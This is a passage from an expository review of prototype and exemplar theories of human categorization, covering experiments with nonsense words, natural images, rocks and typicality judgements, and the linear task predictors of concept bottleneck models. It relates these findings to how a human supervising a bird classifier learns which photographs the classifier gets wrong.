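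Hutchinson and colleagues used this model to simulate answers for both groups, with the same settings for each and a sensitivity that rose during learning. Accuracy rose in the group that saw the words in random order and eventually fell in the other, as it had among the real participants. They then fitted the ordinary prototype and exemplar models to the simulated answers. The exemplar model's advantage grew in one group and shrank in the other, even though the simulated learners had used exemplars throughout.

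Almost all of this change in fit comes from the exceptions. Both models predict high accuracy on ordinary words, so the exemplar model's advantage rises and falls with people's accuracy on the exceptions, which the prototype model must get wrong. In another experiment by Devraj and colleagues, the exemplar model's advantage disappeared when they removed the exceptions and grew when they added more. They concluded that people rely on exemplars when exceptions make it worthwhile, but the result doesn't show that anybody changed strategy, because without exceptions the two models fit about equally well whatever people are doing.

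The simulation shows that exemplars and forgetting can produce the pattern, but not that they did. Hutchinson and colleagues chose its settings partly for convenience. They also fitted the forgetting model to people's real answers, and it did better than either ordinary model. Devraj and colleagues had tried adding forgetting and found no benefit. The critics attribute this to using a fixed rate of forgetting and averaging over trials with very different delays.

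A model that mixed prototypes and exemplars, and let the balance between them change, fitted no better than one with forgetting alone. Hutchinson and colleagues prefer the forgetting model because it is simpler, with one store of memories instead of two, and because people show similar forgetting curves in memory experiments where recent items are no more likely to reappear than older ones. They accept that these data cannot rule out the mixture.

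### Coherent examples and single features

The number of examples may matter less than Smith and Minda's comparison suggests. In *Training Set Coherence and Set Size Effects on Concept Generalization and Recognition* (2020), Bowman and Zeithamova trained each participant under one of six conditions, which varied the number of examples separately from their coherence (how close they are to the category's average). Participants who saw coherent examples learned faster and classified new items better, whereas the number of examples had little effect.

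According to the summary in *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task*, people more often gave prototype-like answers when categories were coherent and exemplar-like answers when they were less so. This fits the contrast between the six-letter and the four-letter words. The number of examples can matter too. Smith and Minda cite earlier work by Donald Homa and colleagues in which larger sets of examples encouraged people to use prototypes. Small sets also tend to repeat more often in an experiment of fixed length, which makes them easier to memorize.

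In *Are there representational shifts during category learning?* (2002), Johansen and Palmeri tested individual learners at intervals on new items chosen to reveal how they were classifying. Early on, people tended to rely on a single informative feature, as if following a simple rule, rather than on overall resemblance. Later they used several features, as one would expect if they were comparing new items with remembered ones. People also differed in how they generalized.

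Smith and Minda tested whether each student might have been attending to only one or two letters. For the categories with exceptions, the best one-letter rule had an average error of 1.70 and the best two-letter rule 1.14, compared with about 0.50 for the prototype model, so a single-feature rule does not describe these students well. No letter was much more informative than the others, so learners had little reason to rely on one. Perhaps people look for a rule when some feature stands out and otherwise go by general resemblance. Both strategies lead to mistakes on exceptions. For example, someone who looks only at the first letter will wrongly group wysezo with the other words that begin with w.

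In Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley's 1994 model, people find a rule that mostly works and then memorize the items that break it. Smith and Minda thought this model agreed with their own account in important ways, since in both, people start with a simple division and master the exceptions later. But they doubted that the model could reproduce more than 200 trials in which people improved on prototypes but not on exceptions.

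### Several processes at once

If behaviour changes this much with practice and materials, people may have more than one way of categorizing. Smith and Minda fitted a model that combined guessing, comparison with a prototype, and memory for individual words. For the large categories with exceptions, guessing soon declined and prototype comparison dominated for about 400 trials, until memorization overtook it. For the small categories, prototype comparison never dominated. The combined model fit the students' performance throughout learning, which neither of the basic models did.

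Brain imaging gives some independent support. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) reports a study that used a task designed to encourage both kinds of learning and tested people at intervals while they learned. During learning, there were signs of both in different brain regions. The prototype signals were in part of the prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. In the final test, only the prototype signals remained. So practice does not always move people towards exemplars, at least in tasks unlike Smith and Minda's.

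Another imaging study, *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, also found both kinds of signal within one task, but only exemplar signals in the hippocampus. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Such studies also depend on the models they might be expected to test, because researchers look for brain activity that tracks the similarities each model calculates. According to the second study's discussion, the two models may differ in how flexibly they fit data.

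How people generalize may not show what they stored during learning. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, participants learned to match individual cartoon animals with their own background scenes. All the scenes were either mountains or forests, but nobody told the participants that these formed categories. When later asked whether new animals lived in mountains or forests, most participants gave answers that the prototype model fitted best. They answered like people who had stored a summary, even though their training had required them to remember individual animals. They may have formed a summary as well, or calculated something like one from their memories when asked.

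A change in behaviour also doesn't require two systems. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes a single system that gets the exceptions wrong at first, improves little on them for several stretches of training, and then learns them. The aim was only to reproduce the general shape of the students' progress, so the result is not evidence that people work this way. But together with the forgetting model, it makes it hard to infer a change in how people represent categories from a change in which model fits their behaviour. Johansen and Palmeri reached a similar view in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?*, where they called that inference "a far thornier issue" than showing that people change the information they use.

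### What to expect from a new supervisor

People who learn from coherent, well-separated examples tend to classify by what is typical. When the categories are small, confusing and often repeated, people behave more as if they remembered each item. Practice helps them master exceptions, but the benefit can fade when an exception stops coming up. Every account has to explain these findings, so we can use them to predict how someone supervising a system will behave without settling the dispute over what people store in memory.

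The volunteer who starts checking the bird classifier must learn a category, the photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Nobody in these experiments was supervising a machine, but if the results carry over, the volunteer will soon form a general idea of that category, perhaps from a single feature such as poor light. This idea will be right about many photographs but wrong about exceptions, such as a sharp, well-lit crow that the classifier misnames because of something in the background, or a murky one that it gets right.

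The volunteer will probably keep trusting the sharp pictures after several such errors. Smith and Minda's students needed more than 200 trials before they began to improve on exceptions, even though two words in every 14 were exceptions and they learned of each mistake immediately. That number depends on the materials and may not transfer, but the volunteer is likely to be worse off than the students, because errors on clear pictures may be rare and the volunteer may not notice them without someone to point them out.

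With practice, the volunteer should come to recognize particular failures, especially ones that recur. That knowledge may not extend far beyond pictures that closely resemble those the volunteer remembers. It is also likely to fade if the failure doesn't recur for some months, and the volunteer will then expect the classifier to do well on that kind of picture again. Trainers could counter this by including known failures among the practice photographs from the start and repeating them at intervals, even when the classifier hasn't made those mistakes recently.

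## Human judgements of natural images and rocks

Smith and Minda knew which features their nonsense words had because they had chosen the letters. Nobody knows exactly which features people use to recognize a dog in a photograph, so nobody can directly calculate how far one dog is from the average dog or from a remembered one.

Researchers can get around this problem by using a neural network to turn each photograph into a long list of numbers, which they can treat as the photograph's position in a feature space. They can then apply the prototype and exemplar formulas in that space and compare the results with people's answers. The comparison also matters for prototype networks and many exemplar-based systems, because they measure similarity in such spaces.

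### Ten thousand small photographs

*Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) tested the models on everyday categories, using 511,400 judgements from 2,570 people. Each person labelled 200 photographs by choosing from ten categories, such as bird, cat, ship or truck. The 10,000 photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing computer vision, and were only 32 pixels wide before the researchers enlarged them.

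The low resolution was useful because it made people disagree. About 50 people judged each photograph. They were unanimous on roughly a third, but on others they split between, say, dog and cat or horse and deer. A good model therefore had to predict what share of people would choose each category, not just which category would be the most common.

Battleday and colleagues represented the photographs in five feature spaces. One used the raw pixel values, and another used a standard description of the edges in each part of the image. The other three came from neural networks. BiGAN had learned to generate images without using category labels, while AlexNet and DenseNet had learned to sort photographs into the same ten categories from 50,000 labelled examples. AlexNet classified 82 percent of the test photographs correctly, and DenseNet 93 percent.

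In each space, they fitted prototype and exemplar models with formulas close to those for the cards and nonsense words, including the response-scaling exponent. The exemplar model compared each photograph with up to a thousand members of each category. The simplest prototype model treated all dimensions alike. A second had one adjustable weight per dimension, like an attention weight, and a third had a separate set of weights for each category.

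The choice of feature space affected the predictions much more than the choice of category model. Predictions were good in the AlexNet and DenseNet spaces and poor in the other three. Only AlexNet and DenseNet learned from labels, and their success is less surprising because these were the same ten labels that the participants had to choose from. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference, since the edge description has about as many as DenseNet. Neither does the architecture, since BiGAN has the same general kind of image-processing layers as AlexNet and DenseNet.

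DenseNet's own label probabilities predicted people's answers about as well as the psychological models did when people agreed. When people disagreed, the exemplar model and the most flexible prototype model did better, after some adjustment to fit human answers. So a classifier's own probabilities may be a poor guide to which photographs its supervisor will find ambiguous, even if its space contains the information to predict this.

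More surprisingly, the two prototype models with adjustable weights did about as well as the exemplar model in all five spaces. Exemplar models had done better in most earlier experiments.

### Why extra dimensions help prototypes

Battleday and colleagues looked for an explanation by simulating categories in spaces with different numbers of dimensions. The simplest categories were single clusters of items. The more complex ones combined two clusters, so a category's average could fall in the gap between them, where the category had few or no members. The researchers trained a prototype model and an exemplar model on some of the items and tested both on new ones.

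The exemplar model was more accurate with complex categories and few dimensions, and its advantage grew with the number of training items. The two models were equally accurate with many dimensions and many training items. The prototype model did well with simple categories, whatever the number of dimensions.

Prototype models can fail when items vary along only a few dimensions. For example, suppose items differ only in size. Category A has one cluster of small items and one of large items, and category B has a single cluster of medium-sized items. Both averages are then medium, so a prototype model can't separate the categories. An exemplar model can, because a small item is close to the other small items.

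This kind of overlap becomes unlikely with many dimensions. Suppose each of two categories has two clusters, and each cluster's centre is drawn at random on every dimension from a bell curve with a variance of 1. A category's average lies halfway between its two clusters, so the expected squared distance from a cluster's centre to its own category's average is 0.5 per dimension, compared with 1.5 to the other category's average.

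Chance variation often reverses that difference on a single dimension, but tends to cancel out over many. The probability that a cluster's centre is closer to the wrong average is about 30 percent with one dimension, 21 percent with two, 2.5 percent with ten, and less than one in a million with 64. Battleday and colleagues estimate that current models need roughly 64 to 1,024 dimensions to classify natural images well.

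The calculation assumes that every extra dimension carries new information about where the clusters are. Dimensions containing only noise would not have this effect. Both the calculation and the simulation concern how accurately a model sorts items. They can explain why a prototype model is about as accurate as an exemplar model in a space with many dimensions, but they can't show whether people categorize more like one or the other.

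Battleday and colleagues raise another problem with their result. AlexNet and DenseNet choose a label by computing weighted sums of the features in their final layer, so training arranges the photographs so that the categories are close to linearly separable. A prototype model should do well in such a space however people categorize. They reply that prototype models also did as well as exemplar models in the pixel and edge spaces, which nobody designed to separate the categories. But neither model predicted people's answers well in those spaces, so the tie is weak evidence.

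### Learning to name rocks

The participants in the photograph study had seen dogs and cars throughout their lives, so researchers could not know which ones they remembered. Nosofsky, Meagher and Kumar (2020), in *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain*, avoided this problem by teaching people categories that were natural but unfamiliar. They chose ten types of igneous rock, including granite, obsidian and pumice, and recruited people who knew little or nothing about classifying rocks.

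Participants learned from nine photographs of each type. They saw all 90 six times and heard the correct answer after every guess. They took a test straight afterwards and another about a week later, which 58 of the 67 people completed. Nosofsky and colleagues designed the experiment to be a difficult test for exemplar models, since earlier researchers had argued that large categories and long delays encourage people to rely on prototypes.

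Each test contained the 90 training photographs, 30 new photographs and 30 altered copies of training photographs. The researchers made each copy by rotating the rock, making it slightly lighter or darker and trimming its outline. The copy still looked a lot like the original, but people could easily tell the two apart. All three kinds of photograph were about equally far from the prototypes of their categories, so a pure prototype model predicts about the same accuracy for each.

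In both tests, people did best on the training photographs, less well on the altered copies, and worst on the new photographs. Simply remembering the training photographs could explain why people did best on those. But the memory in Smith and Minda's revised prototype models is all-or-none and doesn't help with similar items, so only the exemplar model predicts that people will do better on the altered copies than on the new photographs.

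Basalt and diorite were exceptions. People did no better on the copies of these rocks than on new photographs, and the models partly predicted this too. The researchers had chosen at random which rocks to copy, and the ones chosen for these two types seem to have been hard to classify.

Nosofsky and colleagues also fitted the models to the full pattern of answers, including which wrong type people chose. The table shows the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes extra adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better.

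| Model | Immediate test | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 39,952 | 46,921 |
| Prototype plus all-or-none memory | 41,090 | 47,350 |
| Prototype alone | 45,304 | 49,461 |

The exemplar model's lead over the pure prototype model fell from 5,352 to 2,540 during the week. People may have forgotten some of the individual rocks by then, but the exemplar model was still clearly ahead. The expanded journal version, *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* (2022), also concludes that exemplars give a "far better account" of the results.

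The exemplar model's one consistent fault was that it underestimated how well people would do on the new photographs. A model that combined exemplars with prototypes fitted slightly better but had the same fault. Nosofsky and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that their feature space leaves out some features people had learned to use.

### What differs between the two studies

The rock space came from human judgements rather than from a network. Participants in earlier studies had rated how similar pairs of rocks looked, and the researchers had used the ratings to place 360 photographs along eight dimensions, including lightness, grain size and shininess, so that similar rocks were close together. Other participants rated five more properties, such as whether a rock had holes. This brought the total to 13 dimensions, far fewer than in the networks.

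Nosofsky and colleagues, who had seen an early version of the photograph study, listed three differences that made the results hard to compare. They doubted that the numbers in a network's last layers correspond to the basic features people see in objects. They also pointed out that the best prototype models had about ten times as many adjustable weights as the exemplar model, and that nobody knew which examples the participants had learned from.

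The number of weights probably doesn't explain much of the prototype model's performance. In the published version of the photograph study, the prototype model with one weight per dimension had about as many weights as the exemplar model and still did comparably well. Penalizing extra parameters also changed the results little.

It seems to matter more that we don't know which examples people learned natural categories from. The strongest evidence for exemplars in the rock study came from altered copies of photographs that people had just learned. Battleday and colleagues could not have run that test because nobody can make near-copies of the particular dogs a person remembers. People may use remembered dogs in the same way, but the natural-image study could not have detected it.

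Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, raise a different objection to the rock space. The rock models start from people's judgements of how similar two rocks are, but a theory of categorization should also explain those judgements. Such a model also can't be applied to cats until somebody collects similarity judgements of cats. The objection applies to some extent to AlexNet and DenseNet too, since they learned from labels that people supplied.

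How a category's members are distributed in feature space probably matters too. Dogs tend to look like other dogs, but not all natural categories are so compact. In *On Learning Natural-Science Categories That Violate the Family-Resemblance Principle*, Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues found that members of each of the three broad classes of rock (igneous, metamorphic and sedimentary) are scattered through the feature space, so a single average would describe such a class badly.

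The two results are therefore compatible. Prototypes may predict people's answers well for familiar, compact categories, while exemplars do better for categories people have recently learned from a limited set of pictures. A volunteer who has just learned to identify birds from a field guide is probably more like the rock learners, and may be confident about a bird mainly because it resembles one of the guide's pictures.

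### Which photographs look typical

Typicality is a harder test of a feature space than labelling, because a model can label images correctly without ranking their typicality as people do. Inbar and Golan (2025), in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*, used data from an experiment in which people saw five photographs from one category and chose the most and least typical. They analysed 785 categories, each with answers from at least 30 people.

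Inbar and Golan took feature spaces from five networks of the same general design that were trained on different tasks, such as classifying images or matching images with text. They combined each space separately with a prototype model, an exemplar model and a linear classifier, which made 15 models. The linear classifier adds up weighted features, as the last step of an ordinary image classifier does.

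There are 20 ways to choose a most typical and a least typical photograph from five, so guessing gets both right 5 percent of the time. The best model, which used prototypes in the space of an image classifier, got both right 15.3 percent of the time. People disagree about typicality, so no model could have scored near 100 percent. Predicting each person's choices from those of the other participants was right 32.75 percent of the time, which Inbar and Golan treat as the ceiling. The best model covered a little over a third of the distance from guessing to that ceiling, and its lead over some other models was too small to be statistically reliable.

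The linear classifier was clearly the most accurate at naming the category of a photograph, but it did not predict typicality best. A likely reason is that its score keeps rising as a photograph moves further from the boundary with other categories, so an extreme example can score higher than an average one. A volunteer who takes a high score from such a classifier as a sign that the bird is typical may therefore be mistaken.

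The 15 models make different predictions, even though they match human judgements about equally well and none matches them very closely. Inbar and Golan tested whether the predictions differ by simulating people who answered exactly as one of the models predicts. Only the model that had generated the answers reached the ceiling.

The choice of layer within a network may also matter. Inbar and Golan took all their features from the next-to-last layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that convolutional networks, the older type that includes AlexNet and DenseNet, always matched people best in the final layer. Newer networks trained on images paired with text matched people best in the middle layers.

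### When the wrong network fits best

If a network's space doesn't match people's judgements, researchers can adjust it until it does. The usual method replaces each feature with a weighted sum of all the original features, choosing the weights that best predict people's answers. This is much more flexible than adjusting attention weights, which only stretch or shrink the existing dimensions. For a space with 1,000 features, the usual method fits a million weights instead of 1,000.

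Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether the network that best predicts people's judgements after such an adjustment is really the one most like people. They used about 4.5 million judgements in which participants saw photographs of three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a chair, and picked the odd one out.

In a model of this task, the odd one out is usually the object left over when the two most similar objects are paired. If S_bc is the similarity between objects b and c in the adjusted space, and likewise for the other pairs, then:

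chance of choosing a = e^(S_bc/T) / (e^(S_bc/T) + e^(S_ac/T) + e^(S_ab/T))

The constant T determines how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan set it so that simulated answers were as variable as real ones. When two people judge the same three objects, they agree only about two thirds of the time.

Avitan and Golan first adjusted 20 networks to fit the human answers. They then used one adjusted network to generate artificial answers, which they treated as experimental data. They reset all 20 networks to their original spaces, adjusted each to the artificial answers, and tested it on new ones. They repeated this with every network as the source. If the method works, the network that produced the answers should predict them best.

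With a few thousand artificial answers, the network that had produced them came first less than 20 percent of the time. With 100,000, it came first less than half the time, and even with 4.2 million, the figure stayed below 80 percent. Bigger networks had more weights to adjust, but giving all the networks the same number didn't help. The errors were also systematic. A version of OpenAI's CLIP often came first on answers that another network had produced.

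The reason seems to be how much each network's space has to change. Suppose the distances in network X's original space are very unlike those in people's judgements, while network Y's are fairly close. Adjusting X to human answers changes its space a great deal, and the artificial answers come from this new, more human-like space. When both networks start again from their original spaces, X has to relearn the whole change from a limited number of noisy answers, whereas Y needs only a small change. Y can then predict X's answers better than X does. Avitan and Golan's analysis supports this explanation, because the networks that had changed most were the ones whose answers other networks tended to predict better than they did themselves.

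Less flexible adjustments made it easier to identify the right network, but they also made all the networks worse at predicting people's judgements. Avitan and Golan suggest testing networks on images chosen to make them disagree, rather than collecting more judgements of random images. In real experiments, none of the candidate networks is a human brain, so even a method that always picked the right network in simulations might mislead.

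Battleday and colleagues adjusted only one weight per dimension, or one set of weights per category, which is a more limited kind of flexibility. Avitan and Golan didn't test models of categorization, but their results are a reason not to conclude much from small differences between models after any such adjustment. This doubt applies less to the large gap between the spaces that came from labels and the other three.

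### Teaching networks human similarity

Researchers can also adjust a network for the practical purpose of making its judgements more like people's. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues describe a method for this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They argue that networks capture fine similarities, such as those between breeds of dog, better than broad ones. People treat a dog and a fish as similar because both are animals, even though they don't look alike. One of the networks placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because the photographs had similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

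Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted one large network to fit people's odd-one-out answers. They used this "teacher" to answer the same kind of question about a much larger collection of photographs, then trained other networks to reproduce its answers. Human judgements are expensive to collect, but the teacher can generate as many answers as the training needs.

To test the networks, the researchers collected new odd-one-out judgements at three levels. Some questions compared objects from broadly different categories, some compared objects within one category, and some tested the boundary between categories. The table shows how often the networks chose the same object as most people did. Random guessing would match the majority choice 33 percent of the time.

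| Type of comparison | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The networks improved most on the broad comparisons, where they ended up matching the majority human answer more often than people agreed with each other. This is possible because individual people often don't give the majority answer.

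Training also brought the networks' uncertainty closer to people's. Muttenthaler and colleagues used response times as a sign of people's uncertainty. On the broad comparisons, the correlation between response times and the networks' uncertainty was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards. That correlation is still moderate, but this kind of match should help a supervisor anticipate which cases will be difficult for a system.

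Training on similarity judgements also improved performance on other tasks. When the networks learned from only one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of photographs that people tend to recognize but networks tend to get wrong.

Avitan and Golan's warning applies here only in part. After training, a network that gives human-like answers may still represent objects differently from people, but the gains in accuracy are real even if it does. Whether those answers remain human-like on unfamiliar cases matters more to someone supervising a system, and the results on new tasks are encouraging. The bird survey would probably see smaller gains than these, because its volunteers mostly need help with species that look alike, and the training helped most with comparisons between very different things.

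## Concept bottleneck models and adding up features

The networks in the previous section turn a photograph into hundreds of numbers that have no names. A concept bottleneck model also turns a photograph into a list of numbers, but each number stands for something a person can check, such as a striped chest. The list is a bottleneck because the part of the model that gives the answer receives no other information about the photograph.

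### Two halves and three ways to train them

Koh and colleagues started from ordinary image-recognition networks. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match the labels for its concept. The layers up to that point form the concept predictor, and whatever follows is the task predictor. In the bird model, the task predictor gives every species a score:

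score = b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₁₂c₁₁₂

Here c₁ is the estimate for the first attribute, w₁ is the weight of that attribute for this species, and b is a constant. The model's answer is the species with the highest score. Each of the 200 species has its own 112 weights, or 22,400 in all. The knee model has only ten concepts, all graded signs of arthritis such as bone spurs at particular places in the joint.

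Both halves need labelled examples, and Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them. In independent training, the concept predictor learns from photographs and attribute labels, while the task predictor learns from attribute labels and species names. The task predictor therefore never meets an estimated attribute until the model is in use. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the task predictor then learns from its estimates, mistakes included. In joint training, both halves learn at once by reducing a single total:

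total = error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

The designer chooses λ. If λ is close to zero, the model is in effect an ordinary classifier, and training does little to keep its units matched to the concepts they are named after. If λ is very large, training puts accurate concepts first, as sequential training does.

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong attributes | Knee grading error |
|---|---|---|---|
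| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – | 0.441 |

The knee figures are root-mean-square errors on a scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on knees, where the sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network.

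Joint training closed most of the gap on birds because it let the model adjust its concepts to suit the task. The drawback is that a unit that predicts an attribute well may also carry other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning, but it tends to be less accurate because the task predictor learns from perfect labels and then has to use noisy estimates.

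The bottleneck can also protect a model against some misleading cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, such as a forest path, and then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got the species wrong 63 percent of the time, compared with 48 to 50 percent for the bottleneck models. Each attribute occurs in several species, and therefore on several backgrounds, so the background predicts an attribute less well than it predicts a species. A bottleneck might also have helped the wolf classifier that relied on snow, although Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to help.

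### Adding up cues

For yes-or-no features, the prototype model is also a weighted sum. Dividing the item's similarity to one prototype by its similarity to the other, and taking the natural logarithm, gives:

log(S_A / S_B) = c × (distance to B's prototype − distance to A's prototype)

Each distance has one term per feature, so each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever the other features are. In the prototype model, changing the second feature of Medin and Schaffer's cards therefore always divided the odds of A by the same number. In the bird model, each feature likewise changes the gap between two species' scores by a fixed amount. *Revisiting the linear separability constraint* (Levering, Conaway and Kurtz, 2020) calls theories with this property "independent-cue models" and treats prototype theory as the best-established example.

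This property should make the effects of corrections easy to predict. If changing "black wings" from 1 to 0 reduces one species' lead over another by two points, it does so in every photograph, so a volunteer could learn the effect once and rely on it.

Weighted sums are still the usual choice. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) finds them in most interpretability work and discusses only a few alternatives. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) even includes a linear task predictor in its definition of a concept bottleneck model.

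### A case that no weighted sum can solve

Suppose items have three features, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Category A contains 100, 110 and 001, and category B contains 010, 011 and 101. A weighted sum of the features would have to put every member of A above some threshold t and every member of B below it to separate the two categories.

Now take two members of each category and add up their scores:

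score of 110 + score of 001 = (w₁ + w₂) + w₃

score of 010 + score of 101 = w₂ + (w₁ + w₃)

The two totals are equal. But if both members of A scored above the threshold t and both members of B scored below it, A's total would be more than 2t and B's would be less than 2t, so the totals couldn't be equal. Putting A below the threshold and B above it leads to the same contradiction, so no choice of weights and threshold separates A from B.

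Making each feature's contribution more flexible doesn't help. Neural additive models, one of the alternatives in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, pass each concept through its own small network before adding up the results. But a yes-or-no concept can still contribute only one of two numbers. Each pair above has every feature present once and absent once, so the pairs' totals stay equal.

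Two bird species could differ in a similar way. One species might have black males with yellow bills and brown females with dark bills, while the other has black males with dark bills and brown females with yellow bills. Neither plumage color nor bill color alone helps tell the species apart, but the two together identify a bird's species.

The labels that Koh and colleagues used rule out such cases because they are the same for every bird of a species. If no two species have the same list, a weighted sum can identify every species perfectly from correct labels by counting how many of the 112 attributes match each species' list. Only the list for the bird's own species will match completely. In effect, this compares the bird with one prototype per species.

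Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the majority vote ignores differences between sexes and ages. Those differences could make combinations of features matter, so the accuracy of their bird model is weak evidence that a weighted sum can handle species whose members vary.

### What people find easy to learn

If people categorize by adding up separate cues, they should find categories like A and B very hard. In *Linear separability in classification learning*, Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981) tested in four experiments whether linearly separable categories are easier to learn than others. They found no evidence that linear separability is a major constraint on category learning.

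*Linear separability and human category learning*, by Levering, Conaway and Kurtz, describes the fourth experiment, in which participants sorted photographs of faces that differed in hair colour, hair length and smile. They made an average of 39.5 errors on the separable categories and 38 on the non-separable ones. But each group had only 16 people, and only 11 of the 32 participants mastered their categories. The group given the non-separable categories was right 65 percent of the time, slightly below the 67 percent that someone could have reached by looking at a single feature.

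Levering and colleagues repeated the experiment with 270 students, longer training, and simple shapes that were square or triangular, large or small, and black or white. Their non-separable categories were A and B from the proof, with the features in a different order. In the separable pair, one category contained 100, 010 and 001, and the other contained 110, 101 and 011, so counting the 1s was enough to tell them apart.

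They chose these pairs because, in both, members of the same category share the same number of features on average. In the non-separable pair, some members of the same category differ on only one feature (100 and 110 in A, 010 and 011 in B), but in the separable pair, none are that close. The exemplar model gives such close neighbours extra influence, so it predicts that the non-separable categories will be easier, while the prototype model predicts the opposite.

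The table compares the students' accuracy during training with the two models' predictions. The predictions use the same formulas as before, with equal attention to all features and each mismatch multiplying similarity by 0.2. The exceptions are 001 and 101.

| | Separable categories | Non-separable categories | Their two exceptions | Their other four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype model | 83% | 66% | 17% | 91% |
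| Exemplar model | 73% | 78% | 70% | 82% |
| Students | 74.5% | 80.6% | 75.5% | 83.2% |

The students' results are close to the exemplar model's, even though nobody chose the model's settings to fit them. The comparison is rough because the students' figures are averages over 25 rounds of learning, while the model has already stored every item. Levering and colleagues also fitted models that learn step by step and got a similar result. The exemplar version reproduced the advantage of the non-separable categories, but the prototype version could not do so with any settings. In a final test without feedback, only three of the 126 students who had learned the non-separable categories misclassified both exceptions.

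Exemplars don't explain all of the experiment's results. The final test also included 000 and 111, which the students had not seen. Both models predict that 000 will go with 100, 010 and 001, but the students who had learned the separable categories classified such items correctly only 54 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Many students in the non-separable group seem to have used a rule. Of the 88 who did worse on the exceptions, 56 made errors that fit a one-feature rule with memorized exceptions.

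### When separability seems to matter

Other experiments better support the idea that people add up cues. Smith, Murray and Minda (1997), in *Straight talk about linear separability*, objected that earlier studies had mostly used small, poorly differentiated categories. When they repeated those studies with larger, better differentiated categories, prototypes and linear separability seemed to have more influence. Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, point out that participants still found linearly separable categories as difficult overall as those that weren't. But the participants did badly on the exceptions, as people would if they were adding up cues. Smith and Minda's students later did badly on an exception too, "wysezo".

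In 2001, Blair and Homa found that separable categories were easier to learn. Their experiment had four categories instead of two, and Rosedahl and Ashby note that this complicates the definition of separability.

Rosedahl and Ashby suggest that the studies disagree because their materials encouraged different strategies. When features are yes-or-no, people can put a rule into words, and the difficulty depends on the rule's length. Rosedahl and Ashby measure length by counting how many times the shortest rule mentions a feature. The rule for the non-separable category A has five mentions (the first feature is present and the third absent, or the third is present and the first two are absent), and the rule for the separable category has eight. On this account, the students in Levering and colleagues' experiment did better on the non-separable categories because the rule was shorter.

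However, these counts are for rules that must exclude the two unseen items, 000 and 111, from category A. If a learner may put them inside or outside the category, the shortest rules need only four and five mentions, so rule length explains the result less well than it first seems to.

When features vary continuously and no simple rule fits, people have to judge by overall appearance. Earlier studies of this sort had generally found categories easier when a straight line could separate them, but the categories also differed in other ways. Rosedahl and Ashby therefore asked 120 students to sort striped discs that varied in the width and angle of the stripes. Two groups sorted categories separated by a straight line, and the third sorted categories separated by a curve. The researchers matched the curved pair to one of the straight pairs on similarity within and between categories. Among the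 students who judged by appearance, similarity affected accuracy at the end, while the shape of the boundary had no clear effect. Accuracy was 85 percent for the matched straight pair and 82 percent for the curved pair, a difference that was not statistically reliable. It was 77 percent for the other straight pair, whose categories were more spread out.

Most concept bottleneck models use yes-or-no concepts, so experiments with yes-or-no features are the most relevant. These experiments suggest that people can learn combinations at least as easily as sums when there are few features. With large, clear categories, people may add up cues at first and then have trouble with the exceptions. A volunteer who works with the bird classifier may learn combinations or add up cues, depending on the species.

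### What a linear model does with combinations

When the answer depends on a combination of concepts, a linear task predictor has three options, and each has a cost.

A weighted sum can separate the two imaginary bird species if the model has a third concept for the combination, "black with a yellow bill". The sum adds one point for black plumage and one for a yellow bill, and subtracts two if the bird has both. The first species then always scores 0 and the second 1. The new label follows from the existing ones, so nobody has to label more photographs. Someone does have to decide which combinations to include, and the 112 bird attributes form 6,216 pairs and 227,920 groups of three.

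Without the extra concept, the model loses accuracy. The best possible weighted sum classifies three of the four types of bird correctly, and five of the six items in A and B. This could be the least harmful outcome for the volunteer, because the error is visible and always affects the same kind of bird.

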